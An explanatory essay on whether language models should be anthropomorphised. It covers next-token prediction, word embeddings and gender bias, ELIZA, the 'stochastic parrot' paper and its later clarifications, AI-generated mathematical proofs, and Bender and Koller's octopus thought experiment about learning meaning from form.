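# Anthropomorphising language models: the stochastic-parrot debate and the human beliefs found in learned word meanings

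## Language models, word vectors and anthropomorphism

A language model is a computer system that predicts text and can generate it. Modern ones, called large language models, run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People type ordinary sentences to these assistants, get ordinary sentences back, and soon start saying that the assistant "knows", "thinks" or "understands". This habit of attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism.

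Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to anthropomorphise language models. Some hold that a language model only recombines the text it was trained on, a view that the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues summed up in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Others think that predicting text well enough requires something that deserves to be described in mental terms. A related claim is that the beliefs and prejudices of the people who wrote the training text end up inside the model. The best-known evidence is that learned word vectors associate many professions with one gender.

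### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens.

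Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. In the textbook's example, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To generate text, even a whole essay, the software repeatedly picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all" in the example, "the" has a probability of .77 of coming next.

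The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training works like a guessing game. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, looks at the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes an error from it:

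error = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

In the example, the error is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word was "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it was "that". The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this many times, without anyone writing grammar or facts into the system by hand.

Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give sentences with the last word missing. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes some literary history. Their list also includes "The professor said that", where the missing word is "he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with men. The same adjustment of weights produces both this association and the fact about Virginia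 Woolf, and the procedure does not distinguish between them.

### From text predictor to chat product

Developers call this first stage pretraining, and a model that has had no further training is awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin describe two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are plausible continuations of the prompt, but neither is useful to the person who typed it.

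Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers continue the next-token training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less so. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and reward correct answers.

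The preferred response in these comparisons need not be true. In one of the textbook's examples, adapted from a published dataset, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruit. The preferred response is a claim not to know, followed by the statement that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie. The rejected response is "Yes." The people who write the examples and judge the responses in post-training can therefore shape the model with their own views and mistakes, alongside those of the original authors.

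The public uses a product built around the model. The product inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text without displaying it. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens and includes the statement that Claude "cares about people's well-being". Because the model receives that statement as input, caring words in its output are weak evidence that anything in the model cares.

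Many products also let the model use tools. The model generates a command, such as a web search, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. Memory works similarly. Using a model does not change its weights, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever it picked up during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A product that recalls a user's name a week later has saved some text elsewhere and fed it back in. "It remembers me" can therefore be true of the product without being true of the model, and "it believes me" requires the same distinction.

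### Words as vectors

A neural network works on numbers, so each token first becomes an embedding: a list of numbers, also called a vector, that represents it. What makes these lists useful is an old idea from linguistics. In the 1950s Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. This is the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the embeddings chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word, but who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is, and another name for it is water spinach.)

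A computer can make much the same guess by counting. For each word, it counts how often every other word occurs nearby, say within four words on either side, and writes the counts in a row. Words that occur near the same words get similar rows. Word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, produces vectors that are shorter and more useful than these rows. It starts with a random vector for each word, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers long, and works through a large body of text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it moves the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" closer together, and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few randomly picked words, such as "Tolstoy".

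The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

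Suppose, with invented numbers, that "tea" has the vector (4, 3), "coffee" has (3, 4) and "gravel" has (−4, 3). Each has length 5, because 16 + 9 = 25. Then

cos(tea, coffee) = (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

cos(coffee, gravel) = (3×(−4) + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0

Doubling "tea" to (8, 6) would leave its cosine with "coffee" at 0.96, because the cosine divides by the vectors' lengths. This division is needed because frequent words have longer count-based vectors and would otherwise look similar to a great many words. Using Wikipedia counts for just three context words, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

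A high cosine does not show why two words are close. "Coffee" and "cup" name different things, but people associate them because they are part of the same everyday event. How much of this kind of association a method picks up depends on its settings. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg on the neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on either side, the nearest words were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With a window of five, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Closeness in the vector space is a statistical association between words, and inferring what anyone believes from it requires further argument.

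Word2vec and similar methods give each word a single fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same numbers in a text about rodents as in one about computers. A large language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but then passes the sequence through many layers, each of which changes the vector at a given position using the text before it. "Mouse" therefore ends up with different numbers after a mention of cheese than after a mention of a keyboard. Researchers search these context-dependent internal states for concepts or beliefs in a modern model. The famous results about gender and professions came from the older fixed vectors and may not carry over unchanged.

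### Perceiving, describing and designing

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties, including mental states, emotions and intentions, to non-human entities, "whether or not such capacities are warranted" by how the system works. In everyday argument, people more often use the word as an accusation. The neutral use is better, because people who make the accusation assume that a model lacks these properties before they have examined it.

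Anthropomorphism refers to several different things people do. One is perceiving a system as human-like, which takes very little to trigger. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of an animation of moving triangles and circles saw pursuit, fear and escape.

People also describe systems in human words, whether or not the systems seem human to them. Someone who complains that a laptop "isn't talking to" the printer has not mistaken the laptop for a person. Jurafsky and Martin keep "learn" and "forget" in their textbook as convenient shorthand, but warn that "understand" and "intend" imply something incorrect about the agency of a language model. The two camps disagree about whether "understand" is incorrect, so Jurafsky and Martin are taking a side. Freire and colleagues raise a subtler worry about grammar. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", ChatGPT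 is the subject of "says", where a speaker normally goes. They suggest that this may strengthen an impression of agency without causing it.

A company can make a system seem human by giving it a name, a voice, emotional language and the pronoun "I". Freire and colleagues call this anthropomimesis and distinguish it from anthropomorphism proper because it concerns how a system is built or presented. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) instead defines anthropomorphism to include both the human-like cues that designers embed and what users project onto them. The two are certainly connected. In the Stanford lecture *Anthropomorphism*, Yang describes how human-like design can lead users to perceive a system as human-like, which can in turn change what they do. But a user may also sense a mind behind a program with no human name or face, and a researcher may use "beliefs" as a technical term for part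 of a model without feeling any sense of company. Evidence that a design makes people feel understood does not settle whether "understands" is the right description of the system.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is the standard example of the gap between the impression a program gives and how it works. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned the user's sentence for keywords, each of which had templates for taking the sentence apart and recipes for building a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", the template matched "you" and, somewhere after it, "me". The recipe dropped the opening, kept whatever stood between the two words, even if it was a nonsense verb, and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

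ELIZA ranked its keywords, placing "everybody" above "I" on the theory that people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. A sentence about everybody laughing could therefore draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If the user's input had no keyword, ELIZA printed a filler such as "Please go on" or reworked something the user had typed earlier. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 words.

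Much of the program's apparent understanding came from its role as a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum observed that the patient supplies this assumption, along with the background knowledge and reasoning ability that the patient credits to the therapist.

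Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to stop seeming magical once someone explained the program plainly. Yet he reported in the same 1966 paper that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, retells two later and better-known stories. In one, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to the program; in the other, professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to widen access to therapy. These anecdotes show that a very simple program can set off this reaction, but not how common the reaction was, since the 1966 paper does not give the number of subjects who were hard to convince. Researchers now call the tendency the ELIZA effect.

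Bender's explanation is that people make sense of language by asking what its author was trying to convey. This means imagining a mind behind the text, and readers do it by reflex, even when a mechanical process produced the words. If that is right, feeling understood by any program is poor evidence that it understands. Bender goes further and holds that large language models, too, only manipulate the forms of language.

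ELIZA alone is not enough to support that second claim. Anyone could read its script and see that it did not track what a conversation was about, but nobody wrote the billions of weights in a large language model, and nobody can simply read them. Weizenbaum also had a stricter test in mind than keeping a conversation going. He asked whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it has been told. In his example, a user says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, and a better program should tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not make this inference because it discarded nearly all of its input, but today's large language models make it easily.

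Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of dealing with a speaker soon fades with ELIZA but survives with large language models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can drop in long conversations, and that even a flawless performance would not prove the impression right, since it might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. Their reply is fair as far as impressions go, but it does not address other kinds of evidence, such as what a model can infer or what its internal states represent.

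### Two separate questions

A table of word2vec vectors can carry traces of the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text, yet hardly anyone would say that the table believes anything. Conversely, if a user tells a chat model that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model may plan around Thursday for the rest of the conversation. If the model has a belief about the meeting, that belief did not come from the people who wrote its training text, since they had no view about that meeting. Arguments about language models often confuse these two cases, so it helps to ask separately whose beliefs a model's learned structure reflects and whether the model itself believes or understands anything.

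## What "stochastic parrot" means and which versions of the claim survive

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) compares language models to parrots in only one short passage. The paper mostly warns about the energy that large models use, training data too vast for anyone to document, and the prejudices in that data. It came out before ChatGPT, and the models it discussed included GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's Switch-C, the largest, with 1.6 trillion. Two of the four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs at Google in the dispute surrounding the paper, which helped to make its title famous.

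The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase "randomized parrots", and the philosopher Regina Rini used "statistical parrot". The 2021 version, "stochastic parrot", caught on, and people now use it for several claims that need separate answers.

### The passage in the 2021 paper

Section 6.1 of the paper offers an explanation for why text from a language model seems coherent. In its main example, researchers gave GPT-3 an opening about a Russian mercenary group, and the model produced further questions and answers, including a detailed military biography of the group's leader.

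Bender and colleagues argue that the coherence of a language model's text comes from the reader, and Bender explains the ELIZA effect in much the same way. People who talk to each other share common ground and know they share it. They have communicative intents, meaning things they want to convey or bring about by speaking, and they keep track of what the other person probably thinks. Readers use the same abilities to interpret text, whether a stranger or a machine produced it.

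Bender and colleagues then say that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. In the paper's famous definition, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

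The account of the reader is convincing, but it does not prove the denials about the model. People perceive coherence in text that lacks it as well as in text that has it. Bender and colleagues write that *if* one side of a conversation has no meaning, the other side's sense of understanding it is an illusion. That claim is conditional, so the argument needs separate evidence that the model's side has no meaning.

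The passage's evidence is its remark about training data, which is wrong as it stands. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, concedes that much of the text on the internet is people sharing thoughts with a listener, but answers that the data records only the surface of those exchanges and leaves out the intent. This is a better argument, but a different one, because it relies on the general principle that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. Bender and Alexander Koller had defended that principle a year before the stochastic-parrot paper, with a thought experiment about an octopus.

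Salvaggio also has trouble with the other two denials. The essay allows that a language model might have a model of "its own" world, a picture that arises from how people write. Salvaggio finds the denial of any model of the reader hardest to accept, because companies use human feedback to adjust the text to an imagined reader. Even a friendly interpreter has to qualify these two of the three denials, which is a reason not to treat the passage as a settled description of today's systems.

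"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" illustrates the practical risks of fluent text with the case of a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. Machine translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The man did have a communicative intent, but a reader mistook the machine's output for it.

### Bender's clarifications of 2026

In May and June 2026 Bender corrected some of the ways people use "stochastic parrot". One correction was that the phrase describes language models, not "AI". Bender argues more broadly in the encyclopedia article that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to chess programs, protein-structure calculators and face matching as well as to text generators. Mitchell also distinguished in 2026 between a language model and the larger systems that companies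 build around one.

The distinction is useful, since when an assistant looks up a train time, a correct answer is partly due to the timetable. But it does little to defend the original claim, because in most of the impressive cases the language model's output determines what to look up and how to use the result.

Bender also says that "stochastic" already allows for new combinations, so producing a sentence that appears nowhere on the internet does not refute the phrase. This is correct, since even a crude program that picks words at random from a table often produces new sentences. But it means that "stitching together" adds little to the claim, because every English sentence combines forms that its author has met before. The remaining dispute is over whether the stitching is haphazard and whether it involves any reference to meaning.

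The most ambitious clarification, that the phrase is a description and not an empirical hypothesis, does not put it beyond the reach of test results, because descriptions can be false. The 2021 paper makes several descriptive claims that can be tested. One is that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, which is a claim about what is going on inside an existing system. In section 5, Bender and colleagues say that no actual language understanding is taking place, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". They were appealing to experiments, so later experiments can count against them. Bender (2024), a set of lecture slides titled *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, goes further and states that the only thing a model learns is which characters are likely to come next. Showing that a model has learned anything else would refute this.

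Bender is right on one reading. The 2021 paper defines language models as systems trained to predict strings of text, so no discovery could show that a language model was not trained to predict text. But we can't infer from this definition what the training produced, just as we can't infer whether a particular person can do algebra from the fact that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants.

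At least seven claims go by the name of "stochastic parrot":

- A language model is a table of word-chain statistics.
- Its knowledge is frozen.
- It has no goals.
- Its skill is a brittle artefact of training.
- It does not reason.
- Nobody is accountable for what it produces.
- It lacks some inner ingredient that no test could detect.

People who agree that language models are stochastic parrots may agree on very little else.

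### Word counts and transformers

The simplest of these claims is that a language model stores how often words follow one another and uses those statistics to produce text. Some language models, called n-gram models, do work this way. They predict the next word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer, by counting what followed those words in the training text. Bender and colleagues mention one that held 1.8 trillion word sequences.

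Take an invented example. "Leila put the ticket in the suitcase and the passport in the drawer. At the station she opened the suitcase and took out the". An n-gram model that uses the last two words sees only "out the". It computes

P(next word) = count("out the" + next word) / count("out the")

Suppose "out the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed 240 times by "window", 110 times by "door" and twice by "ticket". The model gives "window" a probability of 0.24, "door" 0.11 and "ticket" 0.002. If Leila had packed the passport and left the ticket in the drawer, the right answer would change but the model's probabilities would stay the same.

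Using five words includes "suitcase" but still leaves out what Leila put in it. It also creates a new problem, because most possible five-word sequences never appear in the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and a training text of 15 trillion words contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them, or about one in 20 billion. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are good English, and for those the model must fall back on shorter sequences.

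Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles the story differently. The key operation is called attention. At each position in the text, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and compares it with another list, called a key, at that position and every earlier one. The comparison is a sum of products, as in cosine similarity but without dividing by the lengths. The network converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

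weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all available positions

It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If there were only two positions, with scores of 3 and 0, their weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05.

A transformer could finish Leila's story as follows. In an early layer, the position of the first "suitcase" takes in information from "ticket", the thing that went into it. In a later layer, the final position gives a high weight to that first "suitcase" and a low weight to "drawer", and so picks up "ticket". If the passport were in the suitcase instead, the same operations would pick up "passport". The network doesn't need a record of this particular sequence of words, because it computes new weights for each text.

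Predictions that correctly depend on distant text, in sequences absent from the model's training data, are enough to refute the word-chain claim. Today's assistants make such predictions whenever they answer a question about a long document that someone wrote this morning. Bender and colleagues' definition fits an n-gram model much better than a transformer, although they knew the difference and described it in the same section.

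A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its current state. A transformer is formally a Markov chain if its "state" is all the text that fits into its input. But any computer with a finite memory is a Markov chain in this sense, with or without randomness, so the label doesn't imply that the system is simple.

The claim about frozen knowledge fails for a related reason. On this view, a real thinker revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed after training. The weights usually do stay fixed, but even in 2021 a model could use information in the text it was given, including facts that contradicted its training data. Bender and colleagues described "few-shot" learning as retraining on a very small dataset, but a GPT-3 user could type a few examples into the prompt and the model would continue the pattern without any change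 to its weights. A defender could count only lasting changes as revising a belief, but that would be odd, since a person with severe amnesia can still change their mind during a conversation. It would also make the claim depend on current engineering, because developers can update weights whenever they choose.

### What post-training changes

The 2021 paper described text predictors before companies had turned them into assistants. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 magazine column, illustrates the difference using GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that had only been pretrained. Asked to say in iambic pentameter who was president in 1880, GPT-2 continued the text with something about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. An instruction-tuned model given the same request wrote a mediocre poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president then. The column acknowledges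 that the comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-2 is also much weaker than a modern model.

The column concludes that assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected in the comments that language models predict the next token at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the mechanism. An assistant still assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software still picks one, but fine-tuning changes what those probabilities mean.

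Suppose that a puzzle has a popular wrong answer, which 70% of web pages give, and a correct answer, which the other 30% give. In pretraining, the model gets the lowest average error by matching those frequencies:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

If it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 instead, its average error would rise to about 3.23. Pretraining therefore penalises the model for being right more often than its sources. If developers then train the model further, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other, the average reward equals the probability of the correct answer, which training pushes from 0.3 towards 1. By the end, that probability no longer estimates what people write, and "probabilistic information about how they combine" no longer describes it.

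Pretraining still matters, because reward training strengthens answers that the model already produces some of the time. If the correct answer never came up, there would be nothing to reward. The column says that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages, while the commenter says that almost all of the information is in the pretrained model. These statements could both be true, and neither the column nor the commenter offers a measurement.

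The column also argues that an assistant does more than produce likely text, because it can write deliberately surprising text on request. This ability does not show that the model has stopped predicting. What is likely depends on the preceding text, and after a request for a surprising sentence, a surprising sentence is the likely continuation.

Post-training also bears on the claim that language models have no goals. This version of the parrot claim holds that training reduces error, but the finished model pursues nothing. That was reasonable to say of GPT-2, whose output drifted with the text. Evidence against the claim would be a system that keeps working towards an outcome and changes its methods when blocked. The Argument's columnist was using Claude to modify a computer game when the game crashed, and told Claude only that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found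 the newest screenshot, read the message and fixed the code, after which the game ran. Many people now use models this way every day. These systems have goals in the ordinary sense in which a chess program is trying to win.

The defender can answer that the goal originally came from the columnist, which is true. But employees also work towards goals that other people set, and nobody concludes that employees have no goals. If only a system's "own" goals count, the defender has to explain how to tell whose goals they are, and saying that the system predicts tokens does not explain this.

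### The proofs of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, written by AI, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The formulas have more terms for larger grids, and for 20 rows and 20 columns each one adds up about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant permit a shortcut that students learn in their first algebra course, which needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that none exists, and the new proofs establish this.

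The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, for an n × n grid, Anthropic's proof shows the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (ln n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k × ln n), and (ln n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × ln n for every k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

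These results bear most directly on the claim that a model's skill is brittle because it relies on shallow cues learned in training, which work on familiar material and fail when the material changes. Suppose the right answers in a reading test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones. A system can then score well by looking for "not", and its score will collapse once someone rewrites the test to remove this pattern. Bender and colleagues cited experiments of this type on the models of 2019 and 2020. The experiments were sound, but they showed only that certain systems exploited cues in certain tests, not that every system trained on text must do so.

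Nobody can plant a cue in an open problem, because nobody has the answer. A long proof also leaves little room for error. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the whole argument would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Haphazard stitching wouldn't succeed even with Lean throwing out the failures, because Lean only checks whether an argument is valid, and there are so many possible arguments that blind guessing would never find a good one. The success must therefore come mostly from whatever generates the candidates.

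These proofs do not merely rearrange familiar passages in probable ways, so the "only recombination" claim is false of them in that sense. It is partly true if recombination means building something new out of known ideas, but human mathematicians do that too. Aaronson notes that both proofs use a highly nontrivial compression step and then end with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Neither follows Geometric Complexity Theory, the human research programme that had directly targeted the problem.

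Other results from the same autumn look even less like repetition of the literature. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *The Mathocalypse*, she calls the paper horribly written and says that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes specialists would have expected.

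Another example comes from matrix multiplication, where the best possible method takes roughly n^ω steps to multiply two n × n grids of numbers. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω was exactly 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training text would have favoured 2.

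Another post, Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), uses the phrase in its title as a joke, which some people on social media took seriously and complained about. Aaronson observes in the post that, as of November 20, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, whereas several without one had been wrong. Models still make mathematical mistakes, but brittleness now has to be judged task by task and can't be assumed of every system that learns from text.

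The claim that language models do not reason has two versions. The first is that models cannot draw correct conclusions in unfamiliar cases, which was arguable for GPT-3 but is false now. The second is that they can, but by the wrong kind of process. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, holds that reasoning requires explicit operations on symbols and variables. Researchers can test this, at least in principle, by looking for such operations inside a network. The scope of the objection is also less clear now that models write Lean proofs, which consist of explicit operations on symbols. A critic who insists that this isn't *real* reasoning, without naming a process that is missing, has not yet made a claim that anyone could check.

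Much of the public argument about these proofs is instead about whether humans understand them. The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. By that standard the Lean file may not be a proof, but it would still be strong evidence about the abilities of the system that produced it.

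Not all the results are opaque. In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a classic problem, finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, but they understood the argument well enough to verify and simplify it themselves.

Defenders of the stochastic-parrot claim can point out that a Lean proof is correct or incorrect purely because of its form, and can be checked using only the symbols. Success at writing such proofs shows that a model can do far more with form than "haphazardly stitching" suggests. But it is poor evidence that the model's words about mangoes are connected to mangoes, and no evidence of communicative intent.

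### Accountability and the untestable remainder

Developers can steer a language model towards a style or a topic, and this might look like communicative intent. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio similarly defines parrots as systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability.

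More capable models would not resolve this concern. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that "no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for" the document, and that complaint would stand even if every line were perfect. Similarly, a doctor who gives bad medical advice has to answer for it, and people are right to ask who is responsible when a chatbot gives such advice.

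But accountability is a poor test for intent, because each can exist without the other. The writer of an anonymous leaflet means something by it, though nobody can hold the writer to account. And if a company accepted full legal liability for every sentence its chatbot produced, the footnote's condition would be met without any change to the model's weights. So this version of the claim survives as a point about how people and companies ought to arrange accountability. It can support the view that a chatbot does not *assert* or *promise*, if asserting and promising mean taking on obligations towards other people, but it cannot show that the model fails to infer or represent anything.

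The last version holds that every machine lacks something essential, perhaps consciousness or a soul, and that nothing a machine does could show otherwise. No experiment can refute this claim, though it may be true. It doesn't depend on how language models work, and would apply just as well to a machine that used no statistics and had never processed human text. Few serious critics of language models defend it openly. People tend to raise it late in an argument, after the testable versions have run into trouble. Asking what result would change someone's mind is a good way to find out whether they hold it.

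## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The stochastic-parrot paper took its view of meaning from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 article by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it processes. If they are right, better results from text-only models would not show that the models had learned meaning.

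In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, roughly half of the responding researchers in the field thought a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

### The argument from form

Form is anything observable about language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth and hands. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and the communicative intents of speakers:

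M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every pair of an expression and an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. For example, a speaker might say "It's cold in here" to get someone to shut the window, or to complain about the landlord. Understanding an expression means retrieving i given e.

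Listeners rely on conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whoever is speaking. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions e with their conventional meanings s. A listener who hears e recovers s, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent i. In an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, someone advises against inviting "two China trips" to the same party. The phrase conventionally refers to journeys, but listeners work out that it means people who have recently been to China.

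The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Meaning is the relation M, and the intents in it are about something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world.
- Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.
- Training text contains expressions, but no intents or conventional meanings.
- Expressions alone are not enough to work out which intents or conventional meanings they pair with.
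- So a system trained only on text can learn neither M nor C.

Experiments cannot refute the definitions of meaning and understanding, so critics can only propose better ones. What training text contains and what a learner can work out from it, however, are questions of fact.

Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, complains that Bender and Koller's argument is true by definition, since they define meaning as involving something outside language and then observe that text is language. But a definition of meaning doesn't settle what a learner can infer. A doctor who observes only symptoms can often infer an infection, even though the infection isn't itself a symptom. Bender and Koller's argument also needs the claim that no learner could infer meaning from text in this way, which could be false.

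### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time he learns to predict B's replies very accurately. He has never visited either island, so he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

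The lonely octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. He handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. A is satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat A first.

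The story mixes two abilities. Picking out a coconut takes eyes or hands as well as language, but a system without a body could in principle give good advice about a bear, because that takes only text.

A variant of the thought experiment uses computer code to avoid the complications of bodies and social life. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. A program's meaning here is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program containing "return x * 2", but nothing about the shape of the asterisk indicates multiplication.

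In another variant, a model trains on English text and, separately, on many unlabelled photographs. It then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are "ridiculous" and unfair, but they argue that the tests are impossible because of what the training data leaves out.

### The bear prompt and simple arithmetic

Bender and Koller had the text-only model GPT-2 complete a version of the bear scene. In one completion, a survivalist advised strapping the sticks to your chest and running away. In another, the advice was to place the sticks over your head, after which your heart would stop and you would feel no fear. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It produced seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

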